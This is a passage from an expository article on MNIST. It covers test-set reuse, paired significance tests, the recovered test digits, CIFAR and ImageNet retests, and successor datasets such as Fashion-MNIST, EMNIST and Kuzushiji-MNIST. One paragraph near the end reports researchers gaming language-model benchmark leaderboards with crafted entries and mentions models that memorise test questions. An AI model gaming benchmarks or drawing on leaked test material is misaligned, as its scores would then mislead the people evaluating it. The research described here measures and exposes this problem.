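where C measures the complexity of the whole model, including both the features it learns and the classifier that uses them. The paper proves that pretraining has an advantage when m is much larger than n and the whole model is more complex than the classifier alone. Labels then have to determine only the classifier, while the unlabelled data determine the features. Language models usually meet the condition on m and n, as did the restaurant reviews, with 30 unlabelled examples for each labelled one. On standard MNIST the ratio was one to one, so this theorem cannot explain why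 pretraining helped there.

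## Repeated use of the same 10,000 test digits

Every standard MNIST score from these years comes from the same 10,000 test digits. Researchers knew the earlier scores when they decided what to try next, and some may also have used the test digits to compare their own settings. Either practice can cause adaptive overfitting, in which a method scores higher on the test set than on new examples of the same kind because people chose it by its test score.

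Luck alone can produce this effect. Suppose ten networks would each average 140 errors on sets of 10,000 new digits. On any one test set, their error counts would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the networks made their errors independently, the best of the ten would have about 122 errors on average, and the best of a hundred such networks would have about 110. The network with the fewest errors would be no better than the others, and would be expected to make about 140 errors on the next test set.

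The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the problem gets worse when researchers design a new method after seeing how the last one scored, because information about the test set leaks into the design. It recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after one round of competition. MNIST's creators had another 50,000 test digits that could have served this purpose but never released them.

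### Keysers's warning

Keysers warned in 2006 that MNIST scores might suffer from "training on the testing data", a phrase that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits to Duda and Hart. He advised readers to consider how many parameters a group had tuned before trusting its error rate. Ideally, researchers would choose all their settings on other data and run the test once. Hinton and colleagues came fairly close with the 2006 DBN. Although they displayed its test error for weeks, they did not use it to choose their published score.

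Keysers also gave an example of a method that met his standard, the image distortion model, which he had helped to develop. It compares two digits by matching each pixel of one to the most similar pixel in a small neighbourhood of the other, then gives a test digit the label of its nearest training digits. He and his colleagues chose every setting on USPS, a smaller set of digits, and ran the finished method on MNIST once. Its error rate was 0.54%, about the same as the 0.56% of DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM. This shows that a method could come close to the leading scores of the time without being tuned on MNIST's test digits, but not that the other leading methods were equally free of such tuning.

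### The error bar for one score

The usual 95% interval treats the n test digits as independent draws, each of which the method gets wrong with probability p. The number of errors then has variance np(1 − p) and is roughly normal, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. With the observed error rate as p, the interval for the number of errors is

errors ± 1.96 √(np(1 − p))

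The DBN made 125 errors and the SVM about 140.

| | DBN | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 10,000 digits | 125 | 140 |
| Standard deviation | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| 95% interval | 103 to 147 | 117 to 163 |

The intervals mostly overlap. If the two methods had been tested on separate sets of digits, the difference of 15 errors would have a standard deviation of about 16, so nobody could tell which method was better.

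### The paired test for two scores

Because both methods classified the same digits, a sharper test is possible using only the digits that exactly one method gets wrong. The other digits contain no information about which method is better. If the methods share s errors, the SVM makes 140 − s errors that the DBN avoids, and the DBN makes 125 − s that the SVM avoids. The difference is 15 for any value of s, but the number of digits that exactly one method gets wrong is 265 − 2s.

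If the methods were equally good, each of these digits would be equally likely to count against either one, like a coin toss. The difference would then have mean zero and standard deviation √(265 − 2s). A one-sided test at 95% confidence accepts that the DBN is better if

15 ≥ 1.645 √(265 − 2s)

This requires s to be at least 91.

| Errors in common | Digits that separate the methods | Chance of a lead this large if they were equally good |
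|---|---|---|
| 2 | 261 | 18% |
| 60 | 145 | 11% |
| 91 | 83 | 5% |
| 110 | 45 | 1% |

The first row is roughly what independent errors would give. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the SVM is better, needs 104 shared errors instead of 91. The published SVM error rate of 1.4% is rounded, so the one-sided test could need as many as 112 shared errors, if the SVM made 135 errors, or as few as 68, if it made 144.

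The number of errors the methods shared can't be worked out from the two totals. It is known for two stronger systems, because Keysers printed lists of the test digits that each got wrong. DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM made 56 errors and Simard and colleagues' convolutional network made 42, with 20 in common. Their separate intervals, 41 to 71 and 29 to 55, overlap. But only the SVM got 36 of the digits wrong, and only the network got 22 wrong. The difference of 14 is 1.84 times its standard error of √58, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

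Keysers reached the same result by bootstrapping. He drew many new test sets at random from the 10,000 digits, allowing repeats, and the convolutional network beat the SVM on 96% of them.

These two systems shared just under half of the network's errors. If the DBN and the simpler SVM overlapped to the same degree, they would share about 60 errors, too few for the difference between them to be significant. They may have shared more, since neither used any knowledge of images, so it is unclear whether the difference is significant. Even a significant result would apply only to the two trained classifiers. It would not account for a change of random seed, which in Erhan and colleagues' experiments typically changed the number of misclassified digits by 7 to 11.

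### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at 95% confidence gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so anyone who makes many comparisons should expect some. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by allowing each of K comparisons a false-alarm rate of only 5%/K. The correction affects the two calculations as follows.

| Comparisons (K) | Interval for the DBN's 125 errors | Shared errors needed to beat the SVM |
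|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 to 147 | 91 |
| 10 | 94 to 156 | 116 |
| 50 | 88 to 162 | 121 |
| 500 | 82 to 168 | 125 |

After correction for 500 comparisons, the DBN's 15-digit lead would be statistically significant only if the SVM misclassified every digit that the DBN did, plus 15 more. It is unknown how many MNIST experiments researchers ran, but they surely ran more than they published. A 15-digit lead in one of many comparisons was therefore weak evidence that the DBN was better.

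Larger leads remain reliable through many more comparisons. Yadav and Bottou give the example of two classifiers that make 200 and 170 errors, where 40 digits are misclassified only by the worse one and 10 only by the better one. That comparison remains valid in a series of up to 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the interval for the worse classifier's error rate has widened to 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the other's 1.7%. They concluded that a much-used test set can rank methods reliably long after the error rates measured on it have stopped being accurate.

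The Bonferroni correction assumes that researchers fix all their comparisons in advance. When they choose each method in the light of earlier scores, the worst case is far more serious. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compare the two cases for k methods and n test examples. The largest error in any of the scores is of the order of

√(log k / n) for methods chosen in advance

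√(k / n) for methods chosen adaptively, in the worst case

With 1,000 methods and 10,000 digits, these come to about 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants. Someone could reach the worst case by submitting classifiers that guess at random, keeping those that happen to score above chance, and combining them by majority vote. Each score reveals a little about the test labels, and the vote pools this information, so the combined classifier does well on the test set without having learned anything about digits.

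### The recovered test digits

Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST recovered the 50,000 unreleased test digits, so the effect of this reuse could be measured directly. They adjusted their image-processing program until its output closely matched the official training images, starting with the lightest 0 in the set, whose grey edge pixels they could recognise. They did not use the test images to make these adjustments. About a quarter of one percent of the reconstructed training images were shifted by one pixel. In the rest, the largest difference at any pixel was typically 1 grey level out of 255 and never more than 3.

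They then trained a range of classifiers on the official training set and tested each one on the official test digits, on their own reconstructions of the same digits, and on the recovered digits. The last four rows of the table show networks from a public collection of MNIST programs, labelled as in their paper. TFKR-a combines three convolutional networks.

| Method | Official 10,000 (%) | Same digits, reconstructed (%) | Recovered 50,000 (%) |
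|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (three) | 2.95 | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| One hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| SVM | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| VGG-11, convolutional | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, convolutional | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| TFKR-a | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| TFKR-b | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| TFKR-c | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| TFKR-d | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

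The first two columns are almost identical, so flaws in the reconstruction cannot explain the higher error rates in the third. All ten methods did worse on the recovered digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. The error rate of the network with 800 hidden units rose by a quarter.

The ranking of classifiers was nearly the same on the recovered digits as on the official test set. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, as did LeNet-5 and TFKR-b, but the official scores in each pair had differed by only four misclassified digits. The best number of neighbours and the best SVM settings were the same on both sets. For networks with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the official set and 1,100 on the recovered digits, but paired tests on the official set found no significant differences between sizes from 300 to 1,100.

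One SVM with poorly chosen settings did much worse on the recovered digits than on the official test set. On the Yadav and Bottou web page for the paper, Bernhard Schölkopf suggests that this happened because the SVM used a very narrow kernel, which makes it sensitive to the tiny differences in grey level between real and reconstructed images. This explanation does not involve reuse of the test digits.

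The study supports the ranking of methods in general, but it included no DBNs or other pretrained networks, so it did not retest the scores used to argue for pretraining.

### Reuse or different writers

The recovered digits could be harder for reasons other than reuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a method's error on an old test set S and a new one S′ into three parts:

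L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D and L_D′ are the error rates the method would have on unlimited data from the old and new sources. The first bracket combines the effect of adapting to the old test set with chance variation from drawing the old examples. The second is the difference between the sources, and the third is chance variation from drawing the new examples.

That luck is large enough to matter on MNIST. LeNet-5's gap of 0.26 points is about 2.6 standard errors if all the digits are independent. The other nine methods add too little to make this fairly strong evidence, because all ten were tested on the same official digits. If those digits happen to be slightly easy, every method will do worse on other digits.

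The digits are not independent, because each writer contributed many. The 48 Census employees who wrote half of the official test set contributed about 100 digits each. Students wrote the other half, and they wrote about 49% of the recovered digits, so the overall mix barely changed. The students' digits in both sets come from the same 250 writers, and the official ones seem to be a random selection from their work. The employees' digits in the official set, however, were taken as one consecutive block from NIST's files. At about 100 digits each, the rest of the employees' digits must come from more than 200 other people.

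If typical employees wrote a little less neatly than those 48, error rates would rise even if nobody had reused the test digits. This would explain all of LeNet-5's gap if its error rate were about half a percentage point higher on the recovered employees' digits than on the official ones. That is plausible, since early systems were considered good if their error rates on employees' digits were "under 1%". The recovered digits come with writer numbers, so anyone could test this by scoring students and employees separately, but the published tables combine them.

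The nearest-neighbour result also suggests that the official digits are somewhat easy. This method has almost nothing to tune, and its best setting was the same on both sets, yet its error rose by 0.24 points. Reuse is unlikely to explain this rise, but chance could. The network with 800 units had a larger gap, 0.41 points, and some of the excess may come from researchers choosing designs by their MNIST scores for years. Yadav and Bottou concluded that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared. The evidence is stronger for the second claim than for the first, because differences between writers might account for the entire gap.

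### New test sets for photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) ran a similar retest on photographs in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* The pictures in CIFAR-10 fall into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and come from a much larger collection. The researchers chose about 2,000 new pictures from that collection, following the original instructions. They also matched the proportions of narrower categories within each class, because "aeroplane", for example, included many stealth bombers. The accuracy of common convolutional networks fell from about 93% on the original test set to 85% on the new pictures. Retuning the networks' hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 points.

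In 2019 the same group added ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. But the models kept nearly the same order. On CIFAR-10 their accuracies roughly followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

Each point that later models gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. The equivalent figure for ImageNet was about 1.1. If the models had improved mainly by adapting to the old test pictures, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

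Recht and colleagues therefore blamed small differences in how people had selected the pictures. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, varying only what share of human workers had to agree that a picture belonged to its class. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original to 2 points above it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that errors in measuring this agreement had made the main new test set harder than intended. After they corrected for these errors, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, which limits how much of it reuse could have caused.

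These retests cannot rule out that reuse lowers every model's true accuracy by a similar amount, because such a drop would leave the models' order unchanged. Recht and colleagues noted that ruling it out would require a new test set drawn from exactly the same source as the old one. MNIST's recovered digits come closest to that, and they limit any such drop to a few tenths of a point, although the match is imperfect because of the 48 employees.

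### Why reuse did less harm than feared

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for why practice is so far from the worst case. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a competition leaderboard that shows a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, so participants learn nothing from small, possibly accidental, improvements. Researchers who ignore everything except convincing gains over the best published score would voluntarily follow much the same rule. Researchers using MNIST did not always do so. For example, they paid attention to the difference between error rates of 0.40% and 0.39%.

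Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. Across 66 ImageNet models, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When similar models are tested on the same pictures, a lucky test set raises all their scores together, so the best score owes less to luck. They calculate that this similarity allows at least four times as many models to be tested before their scores become unreliable by one percentage point. That margin is too coarse for MNIST, where the DBN and the SVM differed by 0.15 points, but the same reasoning applies to smaller margins.

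*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that adaptive overfitting is harder when a task has many classes, because each score then gives less information about the correct labels. MNIST's ten classes may therefore offer some protection, though much less than ImageNet's thousand.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Recent experiments have measured what happens when researchers deliberately break the rule and tune hyperparameters on the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small artificial task inspired by MNIST in which each example is a one-dimensional signal. For each type of model, they drew 30 random hyperparameter combinations, then chose the best once by validation score and once by test score. They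 repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data.

Choosing by test score raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D and by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. In most cases the gain was smaller than the variation between repetitions. When every type of model was tuned on the test set, the ranking was the same as with proper tuning on three of the tasks. On each of the other two, one pair of nearly equal models swapped places.

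The outcome was different when only one model was tuned on the test set. In that comparison, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival that had ranked above them. This case is more worrying for early MNIST results because they came from many groups with different habits. A table of published scores could include both a carefully validated method and one whose makers had picked their best test result without saying so. Groups also put unequal effort into tuning, which was a separate problem.

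Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which does not learn from earlier results. They acknowledge that a person tuning step by step might overfit the test set more. The groups working on pretraining mostly tuned their deep networks that way.

Reusing a test set is also safer when each model receives a single error rate rather than a long list of scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks that rate models on several criteria, where a new model can be the best in many different ways. The number of test examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k for k models. When they attacked four language-model benchmarks, their entries came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. This fell to 49% when the leaderboard revealed only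 new records in an overall score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

Language models can also learn from test material directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some of them can reproduce complete test questions and answers, which means the material was in their training data. Adaptive overfitting can happen without such a leak. The MNIST networks learned their weights only from the training digits, so the test digits could influence them only through the people who chose the designs.

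### Ambiguous and mislabelled digits

Some test digits have labels that a reader would dispute. Besides the indistinguishable 4s and 9s, Keysers found others that could be either a 3 or a 5, or an 8 or a 9. One digit is labeled 9 but looks more like a 4. A classifier that answers 9 gets credit, although Keysers would have preferred one that answers 4.

Labels like these have little effect on the comparison of the DBN with the SVM. If ten labels were wrong and both methods gave the sensible answer each time, both would have ten extra errors, which would not affect the paired test. The labels matter far more for the lowest error counts. Ten doubtful labels would be 8% of the DBN's 125 errors, but over 40% of TFKR-a's 24. TFKR-a is already close to the 20 or so errors that Keysers cites for human readers. At that level, a further improvement may only mean that a network's output matches the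 label someone gave an illegible digit.

### Ideas that suit only digits

New test digits can show whether researchers have overfitted the old ones, but not whether their methods work only on digits. A method that relies on dark strokes against an empty background, or on classes that form neat clusters, will do just as well on the recovered 50,000 as on the official 10,000. Keysers's example has the same limit, because the image distortion model was developed without MNIST's test images but was tuned on other handwritten digits.

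Testing for this kind of specialisation requires a different task. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that model rankings often carry over between photograph collections even when accuracies do not. Models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well elsewhere, and they ranked in the same order when researchers retrained them on a collection designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size.

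The early pretraining experiments are less reassuring about results on digits. In Larochelle and colleagues' 2007 study, the DBN had the lowest error on digits with random backgrounds but the highest on photographs of toys, where memory limits kept it small. Testing on new handwritten digits would not have revealed that reversal.

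## Datasets that followed MNIST

From 2009 on, researchers made datasets that could test whether conclusions drawn from digits apply to other images. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs. Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST keep MNIST's format but change what the pictures show.

### CIFAR-10 and STL-10

CIFAR-10 came out of an attempt to train RBMs and DBNs on photographs. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) used a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel colour images, which researchers at MIT and New York University had gathered by searching the web for every concrete noun in an English word database. Earlier attempts to train such models on small colour images had not produced useful filters (the patterns of weights that connect each hidden unit to the pixels).

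Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a model can use much of its capacity modelling this. Krizhevsky therefore whitened the images, applying a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels. Even so, an RBM with 8,000 hidden units, trained on 2 million images, learned filters that looked meaningless. RBMs trained on 8 by 8 pixel patches did learn to detect edges. An RBM with 10,000 hidden units then learned edge filters from whole images, using a faster program that ran on all of a computer's processor cores. When Krizhevsky left out the whitening, the hidden units copied single pixels for a long time before they became edge detectors. He warned that this stage could be mistaken for the end of learning.

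One convenient shortcut from MNIST did not carry over to photographs. In the 2006 DBN, Hinton and colleagues had treated each grey level as the probability that an on-off unit is on. Krizhevsky called this a bad idea for real-valued data. The energy of such a unit changes in a straight line with its value v_i, so the unit can favour black or white but not a particular shade in between. He replaced the bias term −b_i v_i with

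(v_i − b_i)² / (2σ_i²)

where σ_i is the unit's standard deviation. Without input from the hidden units, this term is lowest when v_i equals b_i, which can be any shade. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which probably explains why the shortcut had worked there.

The 80 million images had only the search terms as labels, and these were often wrong. Krizhevsky paid students to check the images for ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page notes that the creators of the larger collection have since withdrawn it because images taken from the web may contain sensitive information.

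CIFAR-10 was in one respect a better test of unsupervised learning than standard MNIST, because Krizhevsky trained his RBMs on 2 million unlabelled images, or 40 for each labelled training image. The MNIST experiments had used the same images for pretraining and supervised training. Krizhevsky's results showed that pretraining also helped with photographs. A linear classifier did far better with the RBM's features than with raw pixels, and the RBM's features were more useful than those learned by a network with random starting weights. His best result came from a network with one hidden layer that started from the RBM's weights and then learned from the labels.

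In 2010 Erhan and colleagues found that pretrained networks on MNIST kept improving up to four hidden layers, but Krizhevsky's pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 did no better with two hidden layers than with one. He suspected overfitting, since the larger network had about 200 million parameters and only 50,000 labelled images. It was also so slow that he tried few hyperparameter settings. His result shows that a finding from MNIST could fail to appear on photographs, though a smaller or better-tuned second layer might have helped.

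STL-10 has ten classes with only 100 labelled training images each, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10, along with a large unlabelled set. The images are also larger, at 96 by 96 pixels. A method that does well on STL-10 has to learn mostly without labels.

### One layer of features from k-means

STL-10 first appeared in a study that compared simple and complicated ways of learning features. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, built one image classifier and changed only the unsupervised method inside it. The classifier worked as follows:

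1. It cut random patches, usually of 6 by 6 pixels, from the training images, and adjusted each patch to a standard brightness and contrast. In some experiments it also whitened the patches.
2. An unsupervised method learned K features from the patches, without labels.
3. The classifier computed these K features for patches at regular positions across each labelled image. The distance between neighbouring positions is the stride.
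4. It added up each feature within each quarter of the image, which gave 4K numbers, and trained a linear SVM on them.

The unsupervised methods included sparse autoencoders and sparse RBMs. The simplest alternative was k-means, a standard clustering method. It places K centres among the patches, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps. It has no learning rate, weight decay or sparsity penalty to tune.

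Coates and colleagues tried two ways of turning the centres into features. The "hard" code is 1 for the nearest centre and 0 for all the others. The "triangle" code uses the distance z_k from the patch x to each centre c_k:

z_k = ‖x − c_k‖

f_k(x) = max(0, mean(z) − z_k)

With four centres at distances 2, 3, 4 and 7, the mean distance is 4. The triangle code is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the hard code is (1, 0, 0, 0). The triangle code records that the second centre was almost as close as the first, and it typically sets about half of the features to zero.

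They first studied the settings shared by all the methods, using only the CIFAR-10 training images, training on some and testing on the rest.

**Number of features.** Nearly every method improved as K rose from 100 to 1,600.

K-means needed whitening because distances between unwhitened patches mostly reflect the similarity of neighbouring pixels. After whitening, the K-means centres resembled the edge filters of RBMs and autoencoders. Whitening had mixed effects on those two methods. It clearly helped the RBM with 100 features, but the advantage disappeared with more features.

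Increasing the stride, the number of pixels the patch moves at each step, from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and a stride of 4 lowered it by at least 5. On a 32-pixel image with 6-pixel patches, strides of 1, 2 and 4 give 729, 196 and 49 positions. A sparse RBM with a stride of 2 did only about as well as hard k-means with a stride of 1.

**Patch size.** Patches of 6 pixels worked best overall, and patches of 12 pixels were no better than smaller ones and sometimes worse.

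The stride result matters because researchers often chose a large stride to save time. If a complicated method computes its features slowly, they may have to apply it at fewer positions, which can lose more accuracy than the method gains.

For the final tests, Coates and colleagues used whitening, a stride of 1, 6-pixel patches and 1,600 features for every method. They used the same settings on the simplest version of NORB, which shows the toys on uniform backgrounds and is much easier than the images that the Montreal networks had classified poorly in 2007. The table shows their accuracies converted to error rates, along with earlier results that they listed for comparison.

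| Method | Layers of features | CIFAR-10 error (%) | NORB error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | none | 62.7 | – |
| Mean-covariance RBM | 3 | 29.0 | – |
| Convolutional DBN | 2 | 21.1 | – |
| DBN | several | – | 5.0 |
| Best earlier deep network | several | – | 2.87 |
| Sparse RBM | 1 | 27.6 | 3.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 26.6 | 3.1 |
| K-means, hard | 1 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| K-means, triangle | 1 | 22.1 | 3.0 |
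| K-means, triangle, 4,000 features | 1 | 20.4 | 2.79 |

### Credit for depth and for the learning algorithm

With 4,000 features, k-means had the lowest published error on CIFAR-10 and NORB. It beat the convolutional DBN on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of about 0.8 points on either side of such a score in a 95% interval. On NORB it beat the earlier deep network by 0.08 points, or about 19 of 24,300 test examples. It is safer to conclude that one layer of k-means features matched the best deep systems than that it outperformed them.

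A group that proposed a new deep model normally compared it with other people's systems, which used different numbers of features, strides and preprocessing. Coates and colleagues showed that changing the stride alone could change the error on CIFAR-10 by several points. Without matching these settings, nobody could tell how much of a new model's lead came from its depth or its learning algorithm. The 2007 Montreal comparison has the same problem, because its deep belief networks could be much larger than its ordinary networks.

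Coates and colleagues strengthened their claim between drafts. In the abstract of the 2010 workshop version, they wrote that simple factors "may be as important" as the algorithm or the depth. They changed this to "more important" in the 2011 abstract, but kept the milder wording in the paper's conclusion. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a blog post about the workshop version, called the work "The Deep Learning Killer".

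"An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning" did not show that researchers could do without unsupervised learning, because its features were still learned that way. Its tables include no results for random features, which would have shown how much the learning contributed. The classifier also relied on patches and their positions, information that methods cannot use on permutation-invariant MNIST, so its success is not direct evidence about the fully connected networks of 2006. The comparison also favored k-means in some ways, since only k-means was given 4,000 features and Coates and colleagues could not feasibly retune the autoencoders and RBMs for every combination of settings.

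*An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* did not test whether more layers would improve its own system. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng later built a system with several layers from similarly simple methods. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 18.0%, compared with 20.4% for the single layer. On STL-10, the error was 68.2% with raw pixels, 48.5% with the single layer, which used images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and 39.9% with the deeper system. Depth may therefore have helped once the simpler design choices were made well, although the later system also had a new way of choosing which features to connect.

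The weak single-layer result on STL-10 led Coates and colleagues to conclude that their method worked best with many labelled images. This is awkward for an unsupervised method, whose features should have helped most when labels were scarce, as they did in Glorot and colleagues' experiments on NORB.

### Clothing in MNIST's format

Photograph datasets differ from MNIST in image size, colour and many other ways, so a program written for MNIST needs changes before it can use them. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a dataset that matches MNIST in image size, number of classes, numbers of training and test images, and file format. A researcher only has to change the address from which the program downloads the data.

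Han Xiao, Kashif Rasul and Roland Vollgraf built Fashion-MNIST from images of clothes, shoes and bags sold by Zalando, the online retailer where they worked. They used one front-view photograph of each product, trimmed the edges, shrank it, sharpened it, and inverted the shades so that the background matched MNIST's. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the photographs' pale background. Zalando's fashion experts had already labeled the products, and a separate team had reviewed the labels.

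On the web page for the Fashion-MNIST dataset, Xiao (2017) argued for replacing MNIST because it was too easy, researchers overused it, and it did not represent modern problems in computer vision. He quoted the common defence that a method which fails on MNIST will fail everywhere, and replied that a method which works on MNIST may still fail elsewhere.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same classifiers on both datasets and averaged each score over five shuffles of the training data. The table gives the error rates for one version of each main type of classifier, with the same settings on both datasets. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees, which classify an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on its pixels.

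| Method | MNIST error (%) | Fashion-MNIST error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 100 units | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Gradient boosting, 100 rounds | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (five) | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Single decision tree | 12.7 | 20.2 |

The first four methods lie within 0.4 points of one another on MNIST and within 2.6 points on Fashion-MNIST. The wider spread somewhat overstates Fashion-MNIST's advantage, because higher error rates also bring more random variation. The standard error of a single score is about 0.17 points on MNIST and 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST, so the four methods span about 2.4 standard errors on MNIST and 8 on Fashion-MNIST. By this measure, Fashion-MNIST separates the methods roughly three times as well.

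Fashion-MNIST was no better than MNIST at separating strong methods from a simple one. An SVM beat logistic regression, a linear classifier, by 5.6 points on MNIST and 5.5 on Fashion-MNIST. MNIST is weak mainly for comparing methods that are already good, and the pretraining papers used it for that purpose.

Some conclusions do change on Fashion-MNIST. The small neural network ranked second among the seven methods on digits but fourth on clothes. Xiao and colleagues also tried other SVM settings. A polynomial kernel gave the lowest error on MNIST, at 2.2%, while the Gaussian kernel was best on Fashion-MNIST. Choosing the kernel by its MNIST results would have raised the error on clothes by 0.7 points. The benchmark included no RBMs, DBNs or pretrained autoencoders, so it does not retest pretraining.

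A dataset can also be harder than MNIST because its images are ambiguous. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of 83.5% for human accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, slightly worse than logistic regression. In images this small, people often can't tell a shirt from a T-shirt or a coat. Part of a classifier's improvement may therefore come from learning how Zalando assigns products to categories, just as the last few errors on MNIST depend on how illegible digits were labeled.

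### Letters and cursive Japanese

EMNIST comes from the same NIST handwriting collection as MNIST. The full collection has 814,255 characters, about half of them letters, but its old file format made it difficult to use. In *EMNIST*, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) converted all of it to 28 by 28 pixel images and arranged it as six datasets. One has a separate class for each of the 62 digits and letters. Another merges capital and small letters that look alike, such as C and c, and has an equal number of examples in each of its 47 classes. The smaller, balanced datasets come with a standard validation set, which MNIST lacks.

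Cohen and colleagues tested a linear classifier and a simple network with 10,000 hidden units. They left the network's hidden weights random and calculated its output weights directly. On the balanced set of 47 classes, the linear classifier had an error of 49.1% and the network 22.0%. On letters alone, the errors were 44.2% and 14.9%. Digits remained easy even in a larger set of 280,000. The paper reports the network's error on that set as 2.8% in the text and 4.1% in the summary table, both far below its error on letters.

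Much of the extra difficulty comes from characters that look alike. The network most often confused I with L and G with Q. Shrinking every character to fit the same frame also removed differences in size, which help readers tell capitals from small letters. Cireşan and colleagues built a group of seven convolutional networks that had an error of 0.27% on MNIST, but a group of the same kind had an error of about 7.6% on NIST's letters.

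The conversion affected the scores. Cohen and colleagues made one dataset with the same number of digits as MNIST but enlarged each digit to fill more of the frame. The random-weight network did better on it than on the original MNIST at every size they tried. They thought the larger digits helped by leaving fewer blank pixels and preserving more detail.

Kuzushiji-MNIST has ten classes of cursive Japanese characters from 35 books printed in the 18th century. Few Japanese people can now read this script. Each class stands for one sound, but writers could use several very different shapes for it, derived from different Chinese characters. A classifier must give all these shapes the same label, whereas most MNIST digits have one basic shape. Clanuwat and colleagues argued that trained readers can still identify the characters at the dataset's resolution, so the maximum achievable accuracy should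 be higher than on Fashion-MNIST.

"Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature" compares the same five methods on MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. Two of the methods use mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples and their labels. Input mixup blends the images, and manifold mixup can also blend the values in the hidden layers.

| Method | MNIST error (%) | Kuzushiji-MNIST error (%) |
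|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (four) | 2.86 | 8.44 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.94 | 4.88 |
| 18-layer convolutional network | 0.44 | 2.18 |
| The same, with input mixup | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| The same, with manifold mixup | 0.46 | 1.17 |

On MNIST, the network misclassified about two more test digits with either kind of mixup, a difference too small to be meaningful, so testing on MNIST alone would have given a researcher no reason to keep using mixup. On the Japanese characters, manifold mixup eliminated about 101 of the network's 218 errors, or almost half. Clanuwat and colleagues reported only one run of each method, but a change of random seed is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

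### Recent uses of MNIST

MNIST still appears in new papers, often beside its successors, and some uses have little to do with reading digits. *SPreV* (2025) treats the images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as tables of numbers, with one column for each pixel. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) tests a quantum classifier on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and describes Fashion-MNIST as a harder test than MNIST. Such work uses MNIST as an easy first check for an unfamiliar kind of system.

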